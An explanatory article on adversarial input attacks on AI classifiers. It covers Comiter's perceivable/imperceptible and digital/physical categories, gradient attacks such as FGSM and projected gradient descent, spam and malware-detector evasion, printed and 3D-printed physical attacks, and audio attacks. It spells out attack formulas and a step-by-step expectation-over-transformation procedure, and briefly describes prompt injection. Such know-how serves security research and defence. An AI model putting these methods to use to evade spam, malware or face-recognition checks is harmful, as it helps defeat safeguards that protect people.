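# Input Attacks on AI Systems: Perceivable, Imperceptible, Digital and Physical

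## What an input attack is and what the four categories mean

An input attack is a deliberate change to the input of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, meant to make the system err without changing its model. An attacker might alter a picture file before uploading it to a social network, or put stickers on a road sign that a car's camera will film. The software runs as its developers built it but still gives a wrong answer.

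*Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019), a policy report for Harvard's Belfer Center, sorts input attacks into four categories, based on whether a person can perceive the change and whether the altered thing is a digital file or a physical object. Understanding these categories takes some knowledge of how a model turns an input into an answer and where an attacker can interfere.

### From input to label

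A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. A computer stores a colour picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, which record the amounts of red, green and blue. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common size for image classifiers, comes to 150,528 numbers. The classifier performs a long series of simple calculations on them. The multipliers in these calculations are the model's parameters, and a modern classifier has millions of them. The result is one score per category, usually scaled so that the scores add up to 100%. The label is the category with the highest score.

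OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a blog post for general readers, gives the example of a model that outputs "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" for a picture. A very slight change to the picture will probably leave the label, "airplane", the same but shift the scores a little, so anyone who can see the scores learns whether the change helped or hurt the attack.

Developers set the parameters by training. They run many labelled pictures through the classifier and grade each answer with a loss, a number that is small when the correct label scores high and large when it scores low. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the correct label's score. If the picture shows an airplane, an airplane score of 99.9% gives a loss of about 0.001, and a score of 0.1% gives about 6.9.

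To lower the loss, the training program computes the gradient of the loss, which lists the rate at which the loss would change if each parameter alone increased slightly. The program then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with more pictures.

### How the gradient helps an attacker

The same calculus works on the input. Hold the parameters still, and the gradient can have one entry for each pixel value instead, giving the effect on the loss of making that value slightly larger. Belyaeva, Chung and Finalyson (2018), in *Lecture 11*, notes from an MIT course on deep learning, set the two problems next to each other. Writing θ for the parameters, x for the input and y for the correct label, training looks for

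min over θ of loss(θ, x, y)

and the attacker looks for

max over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y), with δ restricted to a set of allowed changes.

Here δ is the perturbation, the difference between the original input and the attacked one. The notes illustrate the result with a photograph of a pig. With faint noise added, it still looks like the same pig, but the classifier labels it an airliner. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err.

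Without a restriction on δ, the attacker could replace the pig with a picture of an airliner. Researchers usually restrict it with a norm, which measures the perturbation's size, and a budget, ε, which is the largest size allowed. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget in this norm lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures, treated as lists of numbers. It allows a larger change in a few places if the rest of the picture changes little.

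Under an ℓ∞ budget there is a simple recipe: move every pixel value by the full ε, up where the gradient entry is positive and down where it is negative. In symbols,

δ = ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x).

A toy example shows why such small steps add up. Suppose a classifier computes its raw score for "cat" against "airplane" by multiplying each of the 150,528 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adding the products. An attacker changes each value by 0.01, one per cent of the full range. If every change has the same sign as its weight, each one adds 0.0001 to the raw score, for a total of about 15. Under the standard conversion from raw scores to percentages, an increase of about 14 is enough to go from 99.9% airplane to 99.9% cat. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.04. The perturbation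 looks like noise to a person, but it has a large effect because it is aligned with the weights, which ordinary noise hardly ever is.

Deep neural networks are not linear in this way, but many behave almost linearly when a given picture changes only slightly. Belyaeva and colleagues present this as one hypothesis for why the attack also works on them. They also warn that a single step is often a poor way to find the worst perturbation. A stronger attack takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and brings any pixel that has gone outside the budget back within it.

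They argue that the success of these attacks is unsurprising, because training minimises the average loss over pictures drawn from an ordinary collection and does not account for someone who chooses inputs to exploit the model's weaknesses.

### Input attacks and poisoning

A wrong answer can also come from a poisoning attack, which corrupts the training data, the training process or the model itself before the model goes into use. In Comiter's example, a face recognition system should admit Alice and reject Bob. An attacker replaces some of the training pictures of Alice with pictures of Bob, so the trained system identifies Bob as Alice and lets him in.

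In an input attack on the same door, Bob would wear eyeglass frames printed with a pattern that raises the score for "Alice" above all the others. Researchers have demonstrated this method against face recognition systems. The training pictures and the parameters would stay unchanged, so the system would reject Bob again if he took the glasses off.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes poisoning from evasion by timing. Poisoning happens during training. Evasion, the research literature's nearest term for an input attack, happens once the model is deployed. Backdoor attacks need access at both stages. The attacker adds a small pattern to some training pictures, relabels them, and later presents an input with the same pattern. The guide classes these attacks as poisoning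 because the pattern works only if the training data has been tampered with. A patch, meaning a visible pattern confined to one area of an image or object, can therefore belong to either kind of attack, and one cannot tell which by looking at it.

Some hostile inputs fall outside both groups. For example, a person may query a model to find out whether a particular medical record was in its training data. The model can leak that information even if it answers every query correctly.

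### What the attacker knows and wants

Computing the gradient exactly requires the parameters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has them and fully knows how the model works. An attacker can plausibly get this access because, as Comiter points out, developers publish many models for anyone to download, and a private model is a file that a thief can copy. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing of the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and see outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters.

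Black-box attackers have several substitutes for the gradient. If the system returns scores, they can make small changes to an input and estimate the gradient from how the scores change. If it returns only a label, they can start from an input that the model already gets wrong and search along the boundary between two labels. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

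An attacker can also train a separate model for the same task, attack that model with full knowledge of it, and use the resulting adversarial examples on the real target. They often work there too, which is known as transfer. An attacker who can't see even the target's outputs can still use trial and error, for example by uploading altered versions of the same content until one gets past a filter and stays up.

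Attackers also differ in which mistake they need the classifier to make. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a cat picture, where a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives one particular wrong label, such as "dog", while an untargeted attack succeeds with any label other than "cat". An untargeted attacker increases the loss for the correct label, while a targeted attacker decreases the loss for the label they want. Bob at Alice's door needs a targeted attack. A person who only wants a surveillance camera to miss them can use an untargeted attack, which is generally easier.

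These distinctions also matter when interpreting test results. Researchers often report a model's robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that it still classifies correctly. This figure means little unless they also state the norm and budget that limited the attack, and the attacker's knowledge and goal.

### The path from scene to model

So far the attacker has changed pixel values directly. Many systems, however, take their pictures from a camera, and a good deal happens before the model receives anything. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review of attacks on the cameras of autonomous vehicles, divide the path into four layers: the physical world, the sensor, data preparation and the application. With the steps written out, it runs as follows:

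scene → light → lens and sensor → raw image → image processor → picture file → model → label

Objects in the scene reflect or emit light, which a lens focuses onto a sensor. The sensor is an array of light-sensitive elements under a mosaic of colour filters, and it turns the light into numbers. Each element records only one colour, so an image processor fills in the other two. The processor also reduces noise, adjusts tones, and often resizes and compresses the picture before the model receives it. An attacker can intervene at almost every step.

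| Where | What an attacker can change | Format |
|---|---|---|
| The object | Stickers, printed patches, patterned clothing, a 3D-printed surface | Physical |
| The space between object and camera | Projected images, laser light | Physical |
| Lens and sensor | Bright or infrared light aimed at the camera, sound or electromagnetic interference that distorts the image | Physical |
| Cable and image processor | Manipulated data fed in after the sensor, or a file with a hidden picture that appears only when the processor resizes it | Digital |
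| The finished picture file | Individual pixel values | Digital |
| The model | Parameters or training data; this would be poisoning | – |

The last column distinguishes physical from digital attacks. In a physical attack, a camera, microphone or other sensor must first capture the altered object, scene or signal. In a digital attack, the altered data reach the model without passing through a sensor.

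Whether a digital or a physical attack is practical depends largely on who supplies the input. A person uploading a photograph controls every pixel. In a car, images pass from the camera to the model inside the vehicle, and Kühr and colleagues note that changing them often requires breaking into the system, whereas anyone can walk up to a road sign and alter it.

The processing an image goes through before it reaches the classifier can determine whether an attack works. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) describes perturbations computed for one particular image processor. They are meant to make a classifier label a picture of a black swan "plane" when the picture passes through that processor, while the same classifier still labels it correctly when it passes through a different one.

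A physical attack designed on a computer has to survive being made and then filmed. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) list four steps in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*: designing the perturbation digitally, manufacturing it, capturing it with a sensor, and attacking the model. Viewing angle, lighting and camera resolution can each weaken or erase the perturbation, so physical perturbations usually have to be stronger than digital ones.

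Sound follows a similar path through a microphone. A language model reads text and may have no sensor at all. An attacker can target such a model by placing instructions in a web page or document so that the model follows them instead of its user's wishes. This is called prompt injection.

### The two axes and the four categories

Comiter calls the two axes format and perceivability. Format is the physical–digital distinction just described. Perceivability is whether a person can notice the attacker's change, not whether they can see the object itself. If an attacker alters a turtle's shell, for example, people can still see the turtle but may not notice the alteration. Comiter calls changes that people can't notice "imperceivable", where most researchers write "imperceptible".

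| | Physical | Digital |
|---|---|---|
| **Perceivable** | A stop sign with pieces of tape on it, which a classifier labels a speed limit sign | A photograph of a celebrity with glasses superimposed by software, which defeats face recognition |
| **Imperceptible** | A 3D-printed turtle with a subtle pattern worked into its surface, which a classifier labels a rifle | A photograph of a panda with faint noise added, which a classifier labels a gibbon |

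The "tape" was a set of black and white stickers that Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) used in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. The turtle comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* by Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018).

Whether an attack is digital or physical can affect how easy it is to perceive. Cameras lose fine detail, so Comiter expects physical attacks to need larger, coarser patterns in some settings, and considers digital attacks particularly well suited to going unnoticed.

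"Perceivable" can mean several things, and an attack can be perceivable in one sense but not another. One is that a person who inspects the input closely, perhaps with the original beside it, could find the change. The stickers on the stop sign are perceivable in this sense, and the noise on the panda is not. Another is that a person going about their business would notice the change. Drivers see so many scuffed and scribbled-on signs that they may not notice one more, so Eykholt and colleagues shaped their stickers to resemble graffiti and described the result as "visible, but inconspicuous". A third is that someone who notices the change would suspect an attack. People will notice a pair of odd glasses, but will most likely assume the wearer likes them.

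Comiter's perceivable category covers any attack that a person is able to notice, including attacks that nearly everyone overlooks and attacks that everyone sees but nobody questions. Gilmer and colleagues use more exact terms for a related distinction. A perturbation is "indistinguishable" if a person cannot detect it even by comparing the result with the input the attacker started from. A "non-suspicious" input only has to look real, and the attacker need not start from an existing input. For example, an attacker disguised as someone else passes as long as nobody can tell that the face is a mask.

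## Altering digital files, from spam filters to invisible pixel changes (2004–2017)

Spammers made input attacks routine well before anyone attacked a photo classifier. Anyone who opened a message could see the alterations, but this hardly mattered because the message only had to get past the filter. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, Biggio and Roli date its first research paper to 2004. They object to the common practice of starting the history in 2014, after researchers had found the same weakness in deep networks.

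### Good words and bad words

Many spam filters of the time used a method called naive Bayes. Such a filter gives each word a weight, which reflects how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail:

weight(word) = log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks it if the total exceeds a threshold. A word like "free" might have a positive weight, and office jargon might have a negative one. A spammer can therefore keep the sales pitch unchanged and add words with negative weights until the total is low enough.

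Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, each of whom knows the other's costs and methods. In one version the spammer could add up to 20 words to a message. The test data were 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Before the attack the filter missed between 94 and 165 of the spam messages, depending on the penalty for blocking legitimate mail. After the attack it missed all 481. When the spammer instead swapped words for synonyms, the filter missed between 408 and 414.

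The researchers then built a filter that takes the spammer's best move into account. When a message looks legitimate, this filter also estimates how likely it is to be camouflaged spam. It missed between 93 and 164 messages when the spammer added words, about as many as the original filter had missed with no attack, and between 164 and 229 when the spammer used synonyms. However, this filter had an accurate model of the spammer, which a real filter would lack. When the researchers ran the game for many rounds, the spammer and the filter kept adapting to each other. Words that the spammer had overused stopped looking legitimate, the spammer dropped them, and a later version of the filter counted them as signs of legitimate mail again.

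Real spammers can't read a filter's weights, so Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) tested attacks that don't require them. They trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Adding random dictionary words backfired because so many spammers already did this that an average dictionary word made a message look more like spam. Choosing words that are common in ordinary writing, such as news articles, but rare in a public archive of spam worked much better. With the best list for each filter, adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam through. A spammer who could also send test messages to an account behind the filter needed only 30 words.

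A companion paper, *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), showed how to find a nearly minimal change when the filter reveals only whether it blocked a message. The attacker starts with the ideal spam message, which the filter blocks, and a harmless message that it lets through. They turn the harmless message into the spam message one word at a time, keeping each change that still gets through. When no single change works any more, they look for a new change that can replace two of the remaining differences from the spam message. Lowd and Meek proved that, for filters that add up weights, this procedure ends with at most twice the smallest possible number of changed words. In tests it ended with a median of 10 to 34 changed words, depending on the filter and the word list, but took a median of 9,000 to 261,000 queries. The label-only attacks on image classifiers mentioned earlier also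 work along the boundary between two answers, but need far fewer queries.

### Text inside pictures

In 2005 spammers began sending their messages as images, which text filters could not read. Filter developers responded with optical character recognition (OCR), software that extracts text from an image. Spammers then distorted the images to defeat OCR. Biggio and Roli note the irony that the distorted images looked like CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out spammers' bots.

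Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007), in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, measured how well distorted text images worked against SpamAssassin, a popular open-source filter that adds up points from many rules. They took 1,779 real spam emails and replaced the attached pictures with artificial ones, using three distortions they had seen in real spam: random colours, misaligned letters over a background of random shapes, and thin lines that cut through the letters. They kept every picture readable to a person. The filter's OCR plug-in caught all the undistorted pictures. At full distortion, it caught about 66% of those with misaligned letters and none of those with the other two distortions.

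SpamAssassin as a whole did much better. In its best configuration it caught between 75% and 90% of the fully distorted spam, because its other rules detected clues elsewhere in the email, such as a blacklisted sender. Fooling one model may achieve little against a system that also uses other evidence, so success rates against a classifier alone are a poor guide to what an attacker could do in practice.

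### Two discoveries in 2013

Spammers could exploit naive Bayes filters because these amount to a list of words with weights. Neural networks have no such list, but in 2013 two research groups showed that an attacker can use the gradient instead.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, considered any classifier that computes a smoothly varying score g(x), which is positive for malicious items and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts from a malicious item x₀ and solves

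minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

where d measures how far the altered item is from the original. Their algorithm takes a small step in the direction that lowers g fastest. If that step goes beyond the distance limit, the algorithm moves the item back to the edge of the permitted region. It repeats this until g stops falling.

To illustrate the attack, they made a classifier read a handwritten 3 as a 7. The attack could change the picture by up to 5,000 grey levels in total, equivalent to turning about 20 of its 784 pixels from black to white. Their more practical target was a malicious-PDF detector that counts the keywords describing a file's internal structure. Removing parts of a PDF tends to break it, so they allowed the attack only to add keywords. Adding 5 to 10 was almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear detector. The attack worked almost as well when they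 computed it on a substitute model trained on just 100 files labelled by the real detector.

It is unclear whether that attack is perceivable in Comiter's sense. A person who opens the file sees its pages but not its keyword counts, so they might miss an added comment but would notice an added page.

In the same experiments, a neural network at first seemed much harder to evade because its score hardly varied around most malicious files, so the gradient gave the algorithm no useful direction. The attack succeeded far more often after the researchers added a term that pulled the search towards regions where legitimate files are common. Because an attack can fail on a model that isn't robust, measured robust accuracy can overstate how safe a model is.

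Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, studied image classifiers and looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here r is the perturbation, f(x + r) is the network's label for the altered picture, and l is the label the attacker wants. The last condition keeps all m pixel values within the valid range. The exact problem is too hard to solve, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the label l. They searched for a weighting that produced that label with as little change as possible.

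They did this to AlexNet, then a leading network for recognising objects in photographs, and made it label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". The distortion averaged about 0.0065 over 64 pictures, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. This is less than two of the 255 steps an ordinary picture file can record. They found such a perturbation for every picture they tried in every network they studied.

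Random noise was far less harmful than adversarial perturbations. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly after so much random noise was added that people could hardly read them. Adversarial perturbations about one sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Testing a network on images with random noise is therefore a poor way to discover this weakness.

The perturbations transferred between networks. Adversarial digits built for one small neural network fooled a similar but smaller one 20.3% of the time, while random noise of a greater size never did. Perturbations also transferred between networks trained on separate sets of digits, so the weakness could not just be an accident of one training run. Still, success rates varied from 2% to 87% across the pairs of models tested, so an attacker could not have relied on transfer alone.

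### Four ways to measure a change

Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong answer and looked for the smallest change that would produce it. Biggio, Corona and colleagues instead limited the size of the change and moved the model's output as far as they could towards a wrong answer within that limit. Most later research also sets a limit, which gives the attacker's problem from the previous section, with the condition that the norm of δ is at most ε.

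Four norms are common. The last column of the table gives their values for a tiny perturbation of three numbers, δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4).

| Norm | Formula | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of entries with δᵢ ≠ 0 | How many values changed | 2 |
| ℓ1 | sum of abs(δᵢ) | Total amount of change | 0.7 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of δᵢ² | Straight-line distance from the original | 0.5 |
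| ℓ∞ | largest abs(δᵢ) | Biggest change to any one value | 0.4 |

ℓ0 is strictly a count, not a norm, but researchers call it one. Lowd and Meek used it when they counted changed words. The PDF attack used ℓ1, since it limited the total number of added keywords, and Szegedy and colleagues used ℓ2. Research on images has most often used ℓ∞.

The choice of norm matters because a perturbation can be small in one norm and large in another. Changing all 150,528 values of a picture by 0.007 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.007 and an ℓ2 norm of about 2.7. Changing only seven values by 1 gives almost the same ℓ2 norm, but an ℓ∞ norm of 1. A person might miss the first change but notice the second as coloured specks. From 2018, researchers disputed whether any norm captures what people notice.

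### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like simple weighted sums. Earlier explanations had attributed these results to the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

Their argument is the general form of the cat-and-airplane example in the previous section. Writing w for the list of weights, the score of an altered input is

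w · (x + δ) = w · x + w · δ

so the attack moves the score by w · δ. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each entry of δ can be anything from −ε to +ε. The largest increase comes from setting each entry to +ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative. Every term in the sum is then positive, and the total is

w · δ = ε · (abs(w₁) + abs(w₂) + … + abs(wₙ)) = ε · m · n

where n is the number of input values and m is now the average absolute weight. For a picture with 150,528 values and ε = 0.007, the score moves by 0.007 × 150,528 × m, or about 1,054m.

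The budget stays the same however many values the picture has, but the effect on the score grows in proportion to that number, so a given budget has less effect on a low-resolution picture. Images of handwritten digits have only 784 values, and Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger ε of 0.25 for them. They justified this by noting that the digits are almost pure black and white and that people could still read them after the change.

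For a neural network, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss. This gives the one-step recipe from the previous section, which the paper called the fast gradient sign method.

In the best-known demonstration, GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change of ε = 0.007 to the pixel values, which corresponds to the smallest difference an ordinary picture file can record, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person.

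The method also worked on a whole test set of handwritten digits, making a simple linear classifier mislabel 99.9% of the pictures and a neural network mislabel 89.4%. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. The error rate of a model that only distinguishes 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. The method is exact for that model because the model is a weighted sum passed through a fixed curve.

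The linear explanation is less secure for deep networks. Many networks are piecewise linear, so their input space divides into regions, with a different weighted sum in each. If the explanation held exactly, a picture and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lay in different regions, and that the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's fundamental assumption. But a function can bend many times along a path and still rise steadily overall, so small aligned changes may still add up in a network that is not strictly linear.

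### Stronger attacks, and attackers who know less

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) points out, its inventors designed it for speed, and it does not find the smallest perturbation that works. The stronger, many-step attack mentioned earlier is called projected gradient descent. With steps of size α, it is

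xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here ∇ₓ loss is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted one. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01. If the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, then stays there. If the gradient changes sign on the way, the value can turn back, which a single step doesn't allow. The 2013 attack on PDF detectors already stepped and moved back in this way. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) credits projected gradient descent with setting a strong benchmark for white-box attacks.

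All of these methods compute a new perturbation for each picture. A universal perturbation is a single δ that makes a classifier err on most pictures an attacker adds it to. One way to find it is to increase the average loss over a large collection of pictures, so that the result does not depend on any one of them. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call it surprising that such perturbations exist for images. They are convenient for an attacker because they require no computation during the attack and no advance knowledge of the picture.

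A black-box attacker has to rely on queries or transfer. Biggio and Roli argue that even this attacker knows more than the name suggests. Anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that its training data were pictures of animals and its inputs are pixels. The attacker also needs some such knowledge. For example, if a malware detector analyzes programs by running them, adding code that never runs doesn't help the attacker.

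### Attacking speech recognition

Carlini and Wagner extended these methods to sound. They attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a system that turns recordings into text. It splits each second of a recording into 50 frames and estimates which letter the speaker is pronouncing in each one. A separate step then assembles the letters into a phrase. Carlini and Wagner tried to make the system transcribe a recording as a phrase of their choice, and counted an attempt as successful only if every character matched.

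They measured the perturbation's loudest point relative to the recording's, in decibels, which is the ℓ∞ norm on a logarithmic scale. The attack minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's squared ℓ2 norm and the loss for the target phrase, under a limit on loudness. Each time it succeeds, it lowers the limit and runs again, until it finds no solution.

Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings of speech and chose 10 wrong phrases for each. The attack succeeded every time, with an average perturbation of −31 decibels, so its peak was about 3% as high as the recording's. They compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. Most perturbations were between −15 and −45 decibels. At −15 the peak is about 18% of the recording's, and a listener may well hear something. They invited readers to listen to samples, but reported no listening test.

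The same method made clips of classical music transcribe as speech, with distortion at −20 decibels, and made speech transcribe as silence, with distortion below −45 decibels. The single-step method could not make audio transcribe as a chosen phrase. It reduced the loss at first and then stalled, which the researchers took as evidence that the linear explanation does not carry over to sound.

Carlini and Wagner fed the altered files directly to DeepSpeech, and reported that the files stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone. The attack was therefore purely digital, and they acknowledged that it posed a limited threat in the real world. They expected later research to find versions that worked through the air. They could make the examples withstand MP3 compression, but only with perturbations about 15 decibels louder. They also assumed full knowledge of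 the model, and left open whether the examples would transfer to other speech recognisers.

### Whether robust training fixes the problem

One defense against adversarial examples is to train the network on them, as Goodfellow and colleagues did in 2014. At each training step they generated new adversarial examples against the current network and gave the loss on these the same weight as the loss on ordinary examples. The network's error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its accuracy on ordinary digits improved slightly. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two types of noise. This fits the earlier finding that random changes rarely push an input in a direction that causes errors.

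But they tested the network against the same single-step attack they had used in training. When it still misclassified an example, its average confidence was 81.4%. Developers now usually train against projected gradient descent, which is slower because each training step requires several gradient computations for the attack alone.

These defences help substantially but don't solve the problem. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs a standard set of attacks against each defence. In 2024 its best classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, correctly identified about 94% of unaltered pictures and about 74% under attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its full range. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, the best accuracy under attack was around 60%, with changes limited to 4/255.

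Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, often rely on a ready-made image network such as OpenAI's CLIP. An attacker with full knowledge of the model and a budget of 4/255 can reduce an ordinary CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy to roughly zero. Adversarial retraining recovers part of the loss but somewhat lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. These results hold only for the norm and budget tested, so they are weak evidence about an attacker who covers part of the picture with a bright patch.

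The importance of digital attacks outside the laboratory depends on who controls the file. Yan and colleagues write that these attacks mainly succeed in controlled experiments, where the attacker has full access to the gradient. Spammers were an exception because, although they had no gradients, they wrote every word of their messages and could keep sending new versions until some got through.

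## Printed, worn and 3D-printed attacks (2016–2018)

Until 2016, researchers studying adversarial examples for neural networks assumed that an attacker could give the model a digital file directly. But robots, surveillance cameras and phone apps take their own pictures, and it was unclear whether a change of a few grey levels would still have any effect when captured by a camera. Within two years, researchers had fooled classifiers with printed photographs, eyeglass frames, stickers and a 3D-printed turtle. Most of these attacks used changes that were easier to see than those in earlier digital attacks.

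### Printed photographs

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed adversarial pictures and photographed the printouts. Their target was Inception v3, a Google classifier trained on ImageNet, and they had full access to it. They altered pictures in three ways: with the fast gradient sign method, with a version that takes many small steps, and with a many-step version that pushes the picture towards the label the network considers least likely, such as "airplane" for a dog. No pixel value changed by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. They wrote that people perceive such changes as small noise, if at all.

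They printed attacked and unaltered pictures on an office printer and photographed the pages by hand with a phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight ahead. Software then cropped and straightened each picture. They did nothing to help the perturbations survive printing and photographing. The table gives the share of pictures that the network labelled correctly at the largest perturbation budget, with 102 randomly chosen pictures per row.

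| Attack | Attacked files | Photos of attacked printouts | Photos of unaltered printouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Many steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The least-likely-label attack was by far the strongest on digital image files but the weakest on photographs of printed images. The one-step attack, the simplest of the three, lost no effectiveness when its images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the many-step methods find subtler patterns that depend on exact pixel values, so printing and photographing are more likely to destroy them.

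They measured this loss as a destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial pictures that the network labels correctly again after they are printed and photographed. For the one-step attack, the rate was 12.5% at the largest perturbation budget and 61.1% when pixel values could change by only 2 levels.

An attacker might print only pictures that already fool the network with high confidence. When the researchers did this, the one-step attack improved, and the network classified only 5.1% of the photographs correctly. The least-likely-label attack got worse, and the network classified 87.5% correctly. How confidently the network misclassifies a digital file is therefore not a reliable guide to whether the attack will work once the picture is printed and photographed.

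They also held several printouts in front of a phone running an app with a different model, and the app mislabelled some of them, including a picture of a washing machine. This showed that the attack could transfer to another model through a camera, but they did not measure a success rate.

### Why fine noise disappears

Printing causes much of the damage to a digital attack, because a printer can produce only some of the colours that a file can specify and reproduces even those inexactly. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues measured this error in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016) while preparing an attack on face recognition. Changing a whole face in a file by an average of 1.7 steps per pixel was enough to fool the system, but printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 steps per pixel, more than 13 times as large.

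Distance removes detail too. For a simple camera, the size of an object in the picture is

size in pixels = focal length in pixels × real size ÷ distance

In an image from a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a road sign 0.75 m wide spans 2,000 × 0.75 ÷ 30 = 50 pixels at 30 m, and a 5 cm sticker on it spans about 3. At 10 m they span 150 and 10 pixels. Each pixel covers 1.5 cm of the sign at 30 m, so about nine printed light and dark dots, each 5 mm wide, would fall on each pixel and average out to grey. The pattern needs patches several centimetres across to have any effect at that distance.

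Driving closer may not restore the detail, because the software often shrinks the picture before classifying it. If a classifier takes inputs 32 pixels wide, the software shrinks the sign to 32 pixels at either distance, which leaves the sticker about 2 pixels wide.

A camera rarely faces an object squarely. From 60 degrees to the side, a sign and the pattern on it look half as wide. Lighting changes every pixel value, but this often leaves an attack intact. Kurakin and colleagues used software to apply distortions to 1,000 pictures, one kind at a time. Changes in brightness and contrast undid less than 5% of the successful one-step attacks and less than 20% of the least-likely-label attacks. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression undid far more, up to 80–90% for the many-step methods.

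An attacker who alters a physical object can also change less of the image. Digital perturbations usually cover the whole picture, including the background. Eykholt and colleagues point out that someone who alters a road sign cannot alter the scenery behind it, which changes as the car moves.

### Planning for the camera

Studies in 2016 and 2017 found that ordinary adversarial examples often stop working after small changes in viewpoint, which suggested that real systems might not be at risk. Athalye and colleagues responded with expectation over transformation, a method that includes those changes in the attacker's optimisation problem.

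An ordinary targeted attack raises log P(y* | x′), where P(y* | x′) is the probability that the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label y* for x′, the altered version of picture x. Expectation over transformation maximises the average over many distorted versions of the picture instead:

maximise over x′: E [ log P(y* | t(x′)) ], subject to E [ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] < ε

In this formula t is one distortion, for example a rotation by ten degrees with slight darkening. E is the average over distortions drawn at random from T, the collection the attacker expects. The distance d compares the attacked and original pictures after the same distortion, because the difference that matters is the one in the picture the classifier receives. The procedure has five steps:

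1. Choose T, meaning the kinds of distortion and how far each can go.
2. Draw a batch of random distortions and apply each one to the current x′.
3. Run the classifier on all the distorted copies and compute the gradient of their average score with respect to x′.
4. Move x′ a little in the direction that raises the average, minus a penalty for visible difference.
5. Bring any invalid pixel values back into range and return to step 2 with new distortions.

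Suppose an attacker compares two patterns under three viewing angles. Pattern A gives the wrong label a probability of 99% from the front and 1% from each side, so its average log probability is about −3.1. Pattern B gives it 60% from all three angles, for an average of about −0.5. The attacker would choose A when optimizing for a single front-view image, but B when using expectation over transformation.

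Step 3 requires a gradient through the distortion to whatever the attacker controls, which for a solid object is the colour pattern on its surface. Once the pose, lighting and background are fixed, each pixel in a computer-rendered view is a weighted sum of points on that pattern plus a constant. Athalye and colleagues could therefore write the view as Mx + b, where x is the pattern, which is easy to differentiate, and recompute M and b for each new pose.

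The method doesn't guarantee that a pattern will work under distortions outside T. Widening T generally requires a larger pattern, because the pattern has to survive more distortions. If the distortions in T are extreme enough, such as replacing every pixel with a random value, no pattern works.

### Penalties for smoothness and printability

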